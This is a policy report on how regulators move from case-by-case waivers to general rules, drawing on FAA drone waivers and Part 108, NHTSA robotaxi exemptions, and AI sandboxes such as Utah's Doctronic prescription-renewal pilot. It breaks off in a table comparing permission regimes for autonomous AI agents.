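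Companies often tow a robotaxi that has only minor damage but can no longer drive itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which only the other vehicle did, although the automated vehicle is usually the one hit. Counting every tow as a serious crash would make robotaxis look less safe than they are.

The regulator has to collect similar data on the human drivers used for comparison. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for time of day or weather, because nobody publishes how many miles people drive at night or in the rain in each city. The regulator could pay for a survey of those miles in the few cities where exempted vehicles run. It should also check a random sample of companies' crash reports against video, since the companies write the reports themselves.

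Before the first vehicle runs, the agency should publish its plan for analysing the data. Otherwise the company and its opponents can each pick the outcomes that suit their case. NHTSA could have committed, for example, to comparing Zoox's injury crashes after 5 million miles with those of human drivers and of automated cars that have pedals, and to comparing serious injuries after 30 million miles. Zoox would then have known what results it needed to justify a larger fleet, and the agency would have known when it had enough evidence to decide.

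## Turning experience with waivers into a general rule: from Part 107 to Part 108

Even good data doesn't help other operators until an agency turns it into a rule. The FAA has tried to do this twice under Part 107, its 2016 rule for small drones. Pilots could apply for waivers from most of the rule's limits, and the agency expected to relax those limits as it gained experience. The agency made night flight generally lawful less than five years later, but flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the operator cannot see the aircraft, still needs individual permission after more than ten years.

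### Night flight

The FAA left night flight out of Part 107 because it thought pilots would struggle to judge distances in the dark, and that a light might seem to move if a pilot stared at it for several seconds. Applicants for a night waiver had to show that the flight would be safe.

By the end of 2017, 16 months after Part 107 took effect, the FAA had received 4,837 requests to fly at night, according to its 2019 proposal to change the rule, *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People*. It had granted 1,233 and refused 2,256, mostly because the applications lacked necessary information. The other 1,348 probably included some that were still pending and some that applicants had dropped. Requests arrived at about 300 a month, so they passed the earlier example's break-even point of 526 in less than two months.

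In reviewing night waivers, the FAA had concluded that lighting and the pilot's knowledge mattered most for safety at night. It therefore proposed requiring drones to carry an anti-collision light visible for three miles, and pilots to pass a test or complete training that covers night vision and visual illusions. The agency had received no reports of accidents under night waivers. It also cited a trial by the railway BNSF, in which a drone pilot and the pilot of a crewed aircraft spotted each other more easily at night than by day because of the lights.

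The waivers also showed what the FAA could leave out of the rule. Some commenters wanted the FAA to require a particular colour of light. In the final rule, *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021), the agency replied that it had issued more than 4,000 night waivers without specifying a colour, and that nobody had explained how a colour requirement would reduce the risk. It required only that the light flash fast enough to help prevent a collision.

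The accident record is limited evidence because a count of waivers does not show how many flights took place. If each of the first 1,233 holders had made ten night flights without an accident, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one accident in about 4,100 flights. Air ambulance operators pointed out that 49% of their helicopter accidents between 1998 and 2017 happened at night, although only 36% of their flights did. The FAA answered mainly that few crewed aircraft fly below 400 feet in the dark, and that drone pilots must give way to those that do. It needed this argument as well as the waivers to justify the change.

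The night rule took effect on 21 April 2021, according to the FAA's *Operations Over People General Overview*, four years and eight months after Part 107. Much of the delay seems to have had little to do with night flight. The FAA had combined night flight in one rulemaking with flight over people, for which it had granted only nine waivers. General Aviation News reported in August 2018 that security concerns had held up the proposal on flight over people for more than a year. The FAA then decided not to finalise either change until it had settled its policy on remote identification, which helps the police find out whose drone is in the air. The FAA could probably have legalised night flight sooner in a separate rule.

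For flight over people, the FAA relied on other evidence. An advisory committee had suggested categories based on how badly a drone would injure someone it hit, and the agency adopted a version of them. Engineers can measure the force of an impact in a laboratory, so the FAA did not need thousands of flights over people first.

The final rule also set 17 May 2021 as the end date for the night waivers it replaced, and provided free training so that waiver holders could qualify under the new terms. Pilots can still ask for a waiver of the lighting requirement if they have another way to keep the flight safe.

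### Waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight

A pilot who can see a drone can also watch the sky around it for other aircraft. Operators who fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) need another way to do this. Some post observers along the route, while others use radar, sensors or receivers that pick up the positions other aircraft broadcast. Without BVLOS flight, a company cannot easily use drones to deliver parcels or inspect a long pipeline.

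The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) audited the Part 107 waivers between May 2017 and September 2018. Its report, *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), found that the FAA had refused 73% of requests for operational waivers, such as those for BVLOS flight and flight over people. The agency had trouble getting enough information from applicants and explained its refusals poorly. It had inspected few waiver holders. The auditors concluded that the FAA was "missing opportunities to gather information that will help shape rulemaking and policies".

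Unmanned Aerial Online's *OIG Audits FAA on Drone Waivers, Calls for Eight Actions* lists the OIG's eight recommendations. The FAA resisted the one that would have produced the most systematic evidence, a two-year programme of inspecting a sample of commercial operators. It agreed instead to add new oversight tasks to its inspectors' guidelines.

The applicants were partly to blame for the refusals. The FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis* reports that many applications were two sentences or less, which is too little for an official to assess a risky flight. But applicants also had no standard way to present a safety case. The FAA sponsored research by ASSURE (2021), a group of universities, to develop a systematic method for submitting and reviewing safety cases.

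Complaints that the requirements were unclear persisted, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined them in 2023. GAO's *Drones* recommended that the FAA do more to tell applicants how to meet the requirements. It also recommended a comprehensive strategy for integrating drones into the airspace, which GAO still listed as an open recommendation in March 2026. Eno Center for Transportation's *Bridging the Gap* (2023) found that the government still oversaw drones largely "by-exception", because most operators could not comply with the ordinary aviation rules and had to ask for relief.

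Unclear requirements waste applicants' time, and officials who cannot tell an applicant what would be enough probably cannot yet write a general rule either. For night waivers, the FAA had to work out what would be enough because nearly every applicant wanted to do the same thing.

### What BEYOND measured

The FAA launched its BEYOND programme in October 2020 to move drone operations from waivers to established rules. The agency worked with state, local and tribal governments and the companies that flew with them. In June 2025 the inspector general published an audit of this programme and related efforts.

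Access had improved a great deal. McNabb reported in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025) that BVLOS approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, and that the average time to certify a drone delivery company fell from about 2.5 years to between 6 and 8 months. However, the approvals include several kinds of permission, and the FAA had issued only 190 BVLOS waivers, to 134 operators, by October 2024. The 22-fold rise in approvals does not mean that 22 times as many companies were flying. The certification times come from just six companies.

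The programme produced much less evidence on the hardest question, whether a drone can avoid other aircraft when nobody is watching the sky around it. Of more than 44,000 BVLOS flights in the audit, fewer than 763, or about 2%, took place without a visual observer. Observers are a sensible precaution, but they make long flights expensive and do the job the technology would have to take over. Two participants also accounted for 95% of the BVLOS flights, so the results provide little evidence about how other operators would perform.

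Some of the data was also wrong. FAA records showed that one operator had used visual observers on its BVLOS flights, but the operator told the auditors it had not, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. An error about observers matters more than most because flights without them were so rare. The auditors also found that the FAA had assigned some operators to the wrong programme and that its offices did not combine their data.

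The auditors concluded that the FAA was not using comprehensive data to inform its rulemaking. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation said that BEYOND had generated critical data that informed the coming BVLOS rule. Both statements could be true, since the FAA may have used some of the data without analysing all of it. The auditors could not check the proposed rule against the data because the FAA had not yet published it when they reported.

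### Part 108 and the right-of-way dispute

Part 108 is the FAA's proposed rule for routine BVLOS flight. An advisory committee began work on the subject in 2021 and gave the FAA more than 70 recommendations in March 2022, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025). The table shows what has happened since Congress first set deadlines. The comment dates come from the drone software company AirData, and the February deadline from DroneXL (2026).

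| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The FAA misses Congress's deadline for a proposal |
| June 2025 | An executive order calls for a proposal within 30 days and a final rule within 240 |
| 7 August 2025 | The FAA publishes the proposal |
| 6 October 2025 | The comment period closes, with nearly 3,100 comments |
| 28 January 2026 | The FAA reopens comments for two weeks on right of way and the equipment that makes aircraft visible to drones |
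| 1 February 2026 | The FAA misses the executive order's deadline for a final rule |
| 10 July 2026 | The FAA sends the final rule to the White House for review |
| 7 December 2026 | The FAA misses Congress's deadline for a final rule |

The rule was still under White House review on 8 December, as Ryan reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

More than half of the comments concerned right of way. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to all other aircraft. The Part 108 proposal would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. Pilots could avoid this by carrying ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, or a similar approved device. According to Ryan in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026), drones would not have this priority over aircraft that are arriving at or leaving an airport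 or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, opposes the change. It wants to keep the principle that right of way depends on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require BVLOS drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not that aircraft broadcasts its position. AOPA's objection is partly about safety, because the pilot of a small aeroplane at low altitude may not see a drone in time to give way.

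A drone can detect a broadcasting aircraft with a simple receiver, but to find a silent one it needs radar, cameras or other sensors, which add weight and cost. The FAA could have drone operators install those sensors or ask owners of older aircraft to buy transmitters. Collision data could show which arrangement is safer and what each would cost, but not which group should pay.

Waivers could not have supplied all of that data, because a waiver can release a drone operator from a duty but cannot impose a new duty on the pilot of another aircraft. The FAA therefore could not use waivers to test a rule that requires other pilots to give way. It could test only how well drones avoided them. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), each applicant also had to show its own method of detecting and avoiding other aircraft. This makes results from different operators hard to combine.

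There were also too few flights to put a tight limit on the collision rate. BEYOND's first phase recorded 48,383 BVLOS flights. Even if none of them involved a collision, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one collision in 16,000 flights. For the roughly 763 flights without an observer, the limit would be about one in 250. A regulator would learn more from near misses and from staged encounters between drones and crewed aircraft, such as the BNSF night trial.

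Night flight was an easier change because it placed new duties only on the drone operators who benefited. When a general rule would shift duties onto people outside the waiver scheme, the agency should start considering early whether to shift them, because even years of successful waivers will not answer that question.

### Standard scenarios in the European Union

The European Union has a more gradual way to turn individual approvals into general permission. Its main regulation on drone operations, which has applied since the end of 2020, sorts flights by risk into three categories:

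- Open: low-risk flights, within sight and generally no higher than 120 metres, which need no prior approval.
- Specific: riskier flights, including most BVLOS flights, which normally need an authorisation from a national authority.
- Certified: the riskiest flights, such as those that carry passengers, which face requirements similar to those for crewed aircraft.

In the specific category, an operator normally assesses the risks of its flight and proposes ways to reduce them. For some common types of operation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a predefined risk assessment. The operator still needs an authorisation, but it can follow a standard list of conditions instead of doing the full assessment itself.

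The EU requires no individual approval for two types of flight, known as standard scenarios. An operator declares that it will meet the conditions and can start once the authority confirms that the declaration is complete. Under the FDA's De Novo route, by contrast, later companies still need clearance for each product.

The scenarios became available across the EU in January 2024. One covers flights within the pilot's sight over a controlled ground area, which may be in a town. The other covers BVLOS flights over a controlled ground area in a sparsely populated region, where the drone may fly up to 1 kilometre from the pilot, or 2 kilometres with observers. France had used similar national scenarios since 2012, so the EU could draw on years of experience with such flights.

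These limits exclude most deliveries and long pipeline inspections, so their operators must still apply individually. The EU has not solved the problem that is delaying Part 108, but it can stop requiring individual applications for a familiar operation without first settling the rules for every other kind of BVLOS flight.

The FAA has done something similar for farming. By April 2024 its exemptions for agricultural drones covered 38 models, as McNabb reported, and the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts more than 2,000 agricultural operators. The FAA could perhaps have written an early, narrow rule for inspections within a few metres of power lines, where crewed aircraft seldom fly. Instead, it put routine BVLOS flight into one large rule, so operators who would hardly be affected by the right-of-way dispute have had to wait for its outcome.

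### NHTSA's two kinds of rule

NHTSA is also writing general rules. The simpler part of this work is amending standards that assume a human driver. NHTSA proposed its brake-pedal amendment a month before it granted Zoox's commercial exemption, so data from the commercial service cannot have influenced the proposal. The agency had little need for such data, because engineers can check the requirement on a test track. Reviewing Zoox's application was still useful practice for rewriting the other standards.

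These amendments could have the awkward side effect of removing NHTSA's main legal basis for requiring monthly reports, remote assistants and limits on where Zoox's new cars run, because those cars would no longer need an exemption. Zoox would then be in the same position as Waymo.

NHTSA is working separately on performance standards for driving systems, with help from its three-year consortium, A2SCEND, and wants to issue the first ones by January 2029. The FAA published its final rule on night flights 23 months after proposing it. At that pace, NHTSA would have to propose its first standards by about February 2027, which leaves little time for the consortium's results or Zoox's reports to shape the proposal.

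NHTSA could reduce the gap by adding some of Zoox's reporting conditions to the amended standards or to its planned crash-reporting regulation. The agency would still receive the data it needs for the performance standard after the exemptions end, and it would receive the same data from Waymo.

### What lets waivers feed a rule

#### Common data

The FAA could manage without much data on night flight because the waivers were so alike. For BVLOS flight, it needs reports that it can compare across different drones, routes and methods of avoiding aircraft. According to an FAA statement on its data collection, it has drawn up standard monthly reports and requires them as a condition of approval for complex BVLOS flights. In 2025 the inspector general recommended that it also put all its BVLOS flight data into one searchable repository and improve its checks for errors. The FAA agreed and planned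 to finish by the end of May 2026, almost ten months after it published the Part 108 proposal. The people who will write the rule should decide what operators must report before the first waiver is granted, since they know which questions they will have to answer.

#### Published reasons

The FAA publishes the Part 107 waivers it grants but leaves refusals out of its public database, according to the law-firm blog Data Privacy + Security Insider, so someone had to file a freedom of information request to study them. New applicants could copy a successful application but could not easily tell what the FAA would refuse. Publishing short reasons for refusals would help applicants and help the agency draft its rule. Officials can turn a reason they give repeatedly into a written requirement, but they are not ready to write the rule if they give different reasons for similar cases.

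#### A deadline

Congress told the FAA to propose Part 108 by September 2024 and to issue the final rule within 16 months of publishing the proposal. The proposal was nearly 11 months late, which delayed the final rule's deadline by the same amount from January 2026. A fixed date for the final rule would have avoided this, but even a fixed deadline puts little pressure on an agency if nothing happens when it passes.

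Companies also need to know what will happen to their waivers. Ryan reported that the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, the main drone trade group, has asked for provisions to move existing waiver holders to routine operations under Part 108. The night rule's fixed end date and free training are a good model, though BVLOS operators may need more than two months to change their equipment.

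#### Staff for the rule

Waiver requests arrive every day from applicants waiting for an answer, so they easily take staff away from writing the rule. If the FAA had spent only four hours on each of the first 4,837 night requests, it would have used about 19,300 hours, nearly as many as the earlier example allowed for writing a rule. An agency should therefore set aside a few people who work only on the rule and have full access to the waiver data. Staff continuity also matters. According to McNabb, all but one of BEYOND's lead participants had a change of FAA programme manager.

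The FAA's 2026 strategy update lists a Part 107 waiver process improved with AI. Faster review should shorten the queue, but it is not a substitute for a general rule, and it makes it easier to keep relying on waivers. The agency could use part of the time it saves to finish the rule.

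## Waiver schemes for AI systems in force or proposed

Governments have also begun to grant waivers for AI software that does not fit existing law, usually through a regulatory sandbox. This is a supervised programme in which a firm tests a product for a limited time with some legal requirements relaxed. Utah and Texas have created sandboxes by law, and the EU requires its member states to set them up. A US Senate bill and a UK government proposal would create two more. All five cover particular uses of AI, and none is a licensing scheme for the most capable models.

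### Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), amended in 2026, lets the office sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with a company whose AI product conflicts with a state law or rule. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign. The agreement can waive the rule, reduce fines, or give the company time to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

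A company in any regulated field may apply if it has, or intends to have, customers in Utah. It must have the necessary expertise and money, a plan to monitor and reduce the risks, and a suitably limited test. It must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". This is much looser than the equivalent-safety standard that NHTSA applied to Zoox. A company could in principle qualify with a system that makes more mistakes than a doctor, if enough people would gain from easier access to care.

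The office's review, described in *Regulatory Relief Process*, makes up for some of this. An applicant first sends a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, then a longer one, typically 20 to 50 pages. Outside experts in medicine, technology and public health assess the longer proposal. Officials also try to make the product fail. The agreement's first term can last up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

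Companies report to the office every month. The office also expects a public report each quarter, including how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other. The office reports to a legislative committee each year and can recommend new laws.

Most of the activity so far has been in health care. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026. They range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) reports that two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, also agreed to test tools and report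 back.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals

The first of these health pilots was with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and sells video appointments with doctors. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although the state published it under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement lets the AI renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written.

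Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice or discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. The agreement relaxed several telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but patients kept their right to sue.

Utah could waive only its own law. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic therefore depends on the FDA not enforcing federal law as well as on Utah's waiver.

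#### What the AI may renew

The original list had 192 medicines, mostly for long-term conditions. It included lisinopril for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression, contraceptives, blood thinners, aspirin and several vitamins. It excluded controlled substances. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new medicine or change a dose.

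A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle or label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and other medicines. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal; otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

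#### Stages of human review

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Cases covered | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made it harder to leave phase 1. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once it has 250 prescriptions and the office's approval. Good results with vitamins therefore don't count toward advancing blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes in the original list, Doctronic will need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions to move them all out of phase 1.

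These numbers are enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at 1.2%, or about one in 83. Even 1,250 such renewals would leave a rate of about one in 417 possible, which would be worrying for a drug that can cause severe bleeding.

The signed agreement also sets no score that Doctronic must reach to move to the next phase, though it lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. According to the office's FAQ, tools ordinarily have to reach a numerical rate of agreement. Publishing the required rate for Doctronic would let outsiders check whether the company had earned less supervision. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in phase 2,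 but the signed agreement requires it to check them all.

#### Data and results

Doctronic's monthly reports must state how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. They must also cover complaints and include a random sample of cases. The company must report any patient harm it learns of and submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end.

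After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

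In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

Physicians thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious. The office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

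The agreement rates probably overstate the AI's performance. Fierce Healthcare noted that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The second physician saw only cases the first had questioned, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second physician.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might not know anything was missing. A clinician could measure such omissions by independently interviewing some of the same patients and comparing the two histories. The state has started its own review of the cases, which could at least remove the reliance on company physicians.

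#### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects. Without that decision, it said, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

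The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals. The office later set up a working group with the board.

The reply was a good reason not to suspend phase 1, but it did not answer the board's objection to later phases, when the AI will send renewals to pharmacies before a physician has seen them. The state could also have avoided part of the dispute by consulting the board before it signed.

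Critics also object that the AI has too little information. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy publication, quoted a source as saying that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril but the system cannot. Dispensing records also leave out laboratory results, new diagnoses and doctors' notes.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or hold a telehealth appointment before any renewal. It rejected the requirement because many patients have no regular doctor, including about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free appointment, and that it record the reasons when patients decline both.

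The office pointed out that human clinicians also often renew prescriptions without full records. Utah pharmacists, for example, may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. But the memo conceded that this comparison was "not a complete defense", because records matter most for the long-term conditions the pilot covers.

The office also relied on the list of medicines, which it said excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposed requiring blood tests for people taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and current laboratory results for people on certain blood thinners, so the list evidently still included some drugs for which records matter. The memo also proposed extra questions about bleeding and regular physician visits for some medicines. It recommended removing flecainide, a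 drug for irregular heartbeat, and the state has since done so. Butalbital, a headache medicine, is also no longer on the list.

Liability was another problem because Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and exempting the pilot's renewals from the damages limit. It now says that its agreements forbid broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm and require companies to self-insure or buy malpractice insurance.

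### Utah's draft permanent rule

On 24 November 2026, the office published a draft clinical AI law to go before the legislature in 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts systems by what they do before a clinician decides. An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but a licensed provider must approve any clinical action. Systems that act before the clinician decides, or that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review, could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement.

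A review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates each patient's result before the patient receives it and has the power to change it. Checking only a sample of results, or checking them afterwards, would not count. Doctronic's phases 2 and 3 would not meet this definition, so the company would still need a waiver to run them.

The draft would give hospitals permanent rules for assistive tools, but it offers no permanent route for the autonomous systems that the sandbox was set up to test. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, but the office has presumably extended it, since Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running on 1 December. Under the current three-year limit, Doctronic would have to stop its autonomous renewals by October 2028 unless the legislature changed the law.

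The draft is stricter on liability than the early Doctronic terms. No agreement could waive malpractice liability. Whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review could be sued as a health care provider, and patients could recover their full losses from any one of the parties in control, including the developer.

Some supporters of clinical AI want a permanent rule that is much more favourable to it. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do in medicine. The institute compares AI with nurse practitioners, whose role grew through supervised practice. But a supermajority requirement would make it harder for a board to respond to bad results, which fits poorly with a scheme meant to follow the evidence.

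### Texas

Texas created its sandbox in a 2025 AI law that took effect in January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) allows an approved participant to test an AI system without the state licence or registration otherwise required. The Texas Department of Information Resources runs the programme. Tests can last up to 36 months, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*.

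An applicant must describe the system and assess its benefits, including its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, as the law firm Benesch explains. Participants then file quarterly reports on performance, steps to reduce risks, and feedback from the people affected, according to another firm, Jones Walker. The law's core prohibitions still apply to participants, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out. These include a ban on AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully.

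Texas can grant a company a three-year waiver at the outset, whereas a company in Utah has to seek a new decision every year. The longer term is more attractive to investors, but it gives the state fewer natural occasions to demand evidence. Quarterly reports are also a slow way to learn that a system with thousands of users is faulty.

The programme is at an early stage. The same law created an AI council to support innovation and oversee compliance, but GovTech reported in 2026 that appointments were still pending. No results from the private-sector sandbox appear to be public. Texas has a separate programme for public bodies and their suppliers, under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program* (2026).

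### The federal bill, the EU and the UK

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal regulations that impede an AI product. The agencies that enforce those regulations would decide each request, but the White House office could overturn a refusal on appeal. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for a total of up to ten years. Applicants would have to explain why the benefits outweigh the risks to health and safety and the risks of economic damage and deceptive practices.

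Under the bill, an agency would have about 90 days to review a waiver request, and the White House office could treat a lack of response as no objection. NHTSA took 342 days to decide on Zoox's commercial application. If an agency faced a question that hard, a company might get its waiver because the reviewers had run out of time.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may run jointly with other states. Companies can use a sandbox to develop and test a system under an agreed plan before they sell it, and small firms generally get free access. The original deadline for setting up the sandboxes was 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to move it to 2 August 2027.

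A company in an EU sandbox must still meet the AI Act's requirements. If it follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act, but the company remains liable for harm. At the end, it receives a report that it can use to help prove compliance. The sandbox is closer to the FDA's breakthrough programme than to a Part 555 exemption, because both the sandbox and the FDA programme offer advice without changing the standard.

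The UK government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025 and asked for evidence by early January 2026. Firms would test AI under temporary changes to the rules in fields such as health care, transport and professional services. The government asked whether a central body or the existing regulators should run the scheme. It ruled out relaxing certain protections, including those for safety, consumers and workers' rights.

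The table compares the five schemes.

| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (bill) | EU, Article 57 | UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal default | State rules apply, including professional licensing | State rules apply, including licensing and registration | Federal regulations apply | High-risk systems must meet the AI Act's requirements; some uses banned | Existing rules for each sector apply |
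| Test for entry | Possible benefits may outweigh risks; adequate safeguards and resources | Description, benefit assessment and plan to reduce risks | Benefits outweigh risks | Suitable project and agreed testing plan | Not settled |
| Cap | Set in each agreement | No fixed number | No fixed number | Set in each plan | Not settled |
| Duration | 12 months, plus two extensions of 12 months | Up to 36 months | 2 years, renewable up to a total of 10 | Limited time, set in each plan | Temporary; length not settled |
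| Publication of results | Agreements published; quarterly public reports expected | Annual report to the legislature | Annual report to Congress | Annual reports or summaries; individual reports only by consent | Not settled |
| Route to a permanent rule | Office recommends laws to the legislature | Department recommends laws to the legislature | White House office recommends changes to Congress | Authorities can recommend changes to the Act | Government could make successful changes permanent |

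None of the four schemes with a settled design requires an applicant to show that its system is at least as safe as the service it would replace. The EU has less need for such a test because it keeps its requirements in force. The American schemes relax requirements, so safety under them depends heavily on the conditions officials write into each waiver.

### Evidence, access and protection

Supporters argue that lawmakers can learn from sandboxes which rules to change. The Utah office, for example, says it makes its agreements mainly to gather evidence. Zach Boyd, its director, told Fierce Healthcare that some laws block AI products that the legislature probably never meant to block. Supporters also expect AI to make services easier to get. In its proposal, Doctronic noted that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

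The possible health benefit is large but hard to estimate. The office cites research linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, another Doctronic co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the medicine. Renewal software can help when refills run out but does little about drug prices.

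Critics object that a state can waive a licensing requirement before anyone has shown that the AI is fit to do the work. Doctors have to pass examinations and train under supervision before practising. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, whose Health Affairs article TechTarget summarised, wants common standards for deciding when clinical AI is ready. Every developer would then face the same test instead of negotiating its own terms with the state.

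Michelle Mello of Stanford raised two further concerns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found the Doctronic contract unclear about who would be responsible for patients' injuries, and warned that a company might significantly change a tool after the state had accepted it. Utah has since done much to address the first concern. The second remains important because Doctronic hopes to add medicines and could make its system less cautious. After a substantial change, the earlier agreement rates would no longer describe the system in use. Utah could follow the FDA's approach and require Doctronic to pass agreed tests before it releases each new version.

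Utah's entry test does not establish safety, as critics say, but phase 1 of the Doctronic pilot is a form of safety test because a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient receives it. The decision to move to phase 2 is therefore more important than the decision to allow entry. The state should not base it on the published agreement rates alone, given how the company produced them.

The evidence on benefits is even weaker. The office acknowledges that people who choose Doctronic may differ from other patients, so counting renewals will not show whether the service helps people stay on their medicines. The state could use the same dispensing records to compare refill gaps among Doctronic's users with those of similar patients who renew through a clinic. It could also publish the number of cases, serious errors and software changes for every pilot, so that legislators don't have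 to rely only on the companies' accounts when they decide on a permanent rule.

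## Designing permission for highly autonomous AI systems

Utah could review Doctronic's software closely because it did one job, renewing prescriptions from a fixed list. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through a series of actions with little human direction, may write software one hour and order supplies the next. The older regimes for drones, cars and medical devices give regulators some usable ways to permit such a system, but they help least with keeping it within its limits.

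### How far the comparison holds

The table shows how each regime handled five choices that a permit for an AI agent would also involve.

| | Drones (Section 333) | Cars (Part 555) | Medical devices (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of permission | One operator with named aircraft | One vehicle model, up to a fleet cap | One device for a stated use |
| Safety baseline | Ordinary flying rules, or the helicopter a drone replaces | A car that meets every standard | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, or a similar device already on sale |
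| Updates | An amendment for each new aircraft or use | Conditions that NHTSA revises in an operational authorization | Tests agreed beforehand in a change control plan |
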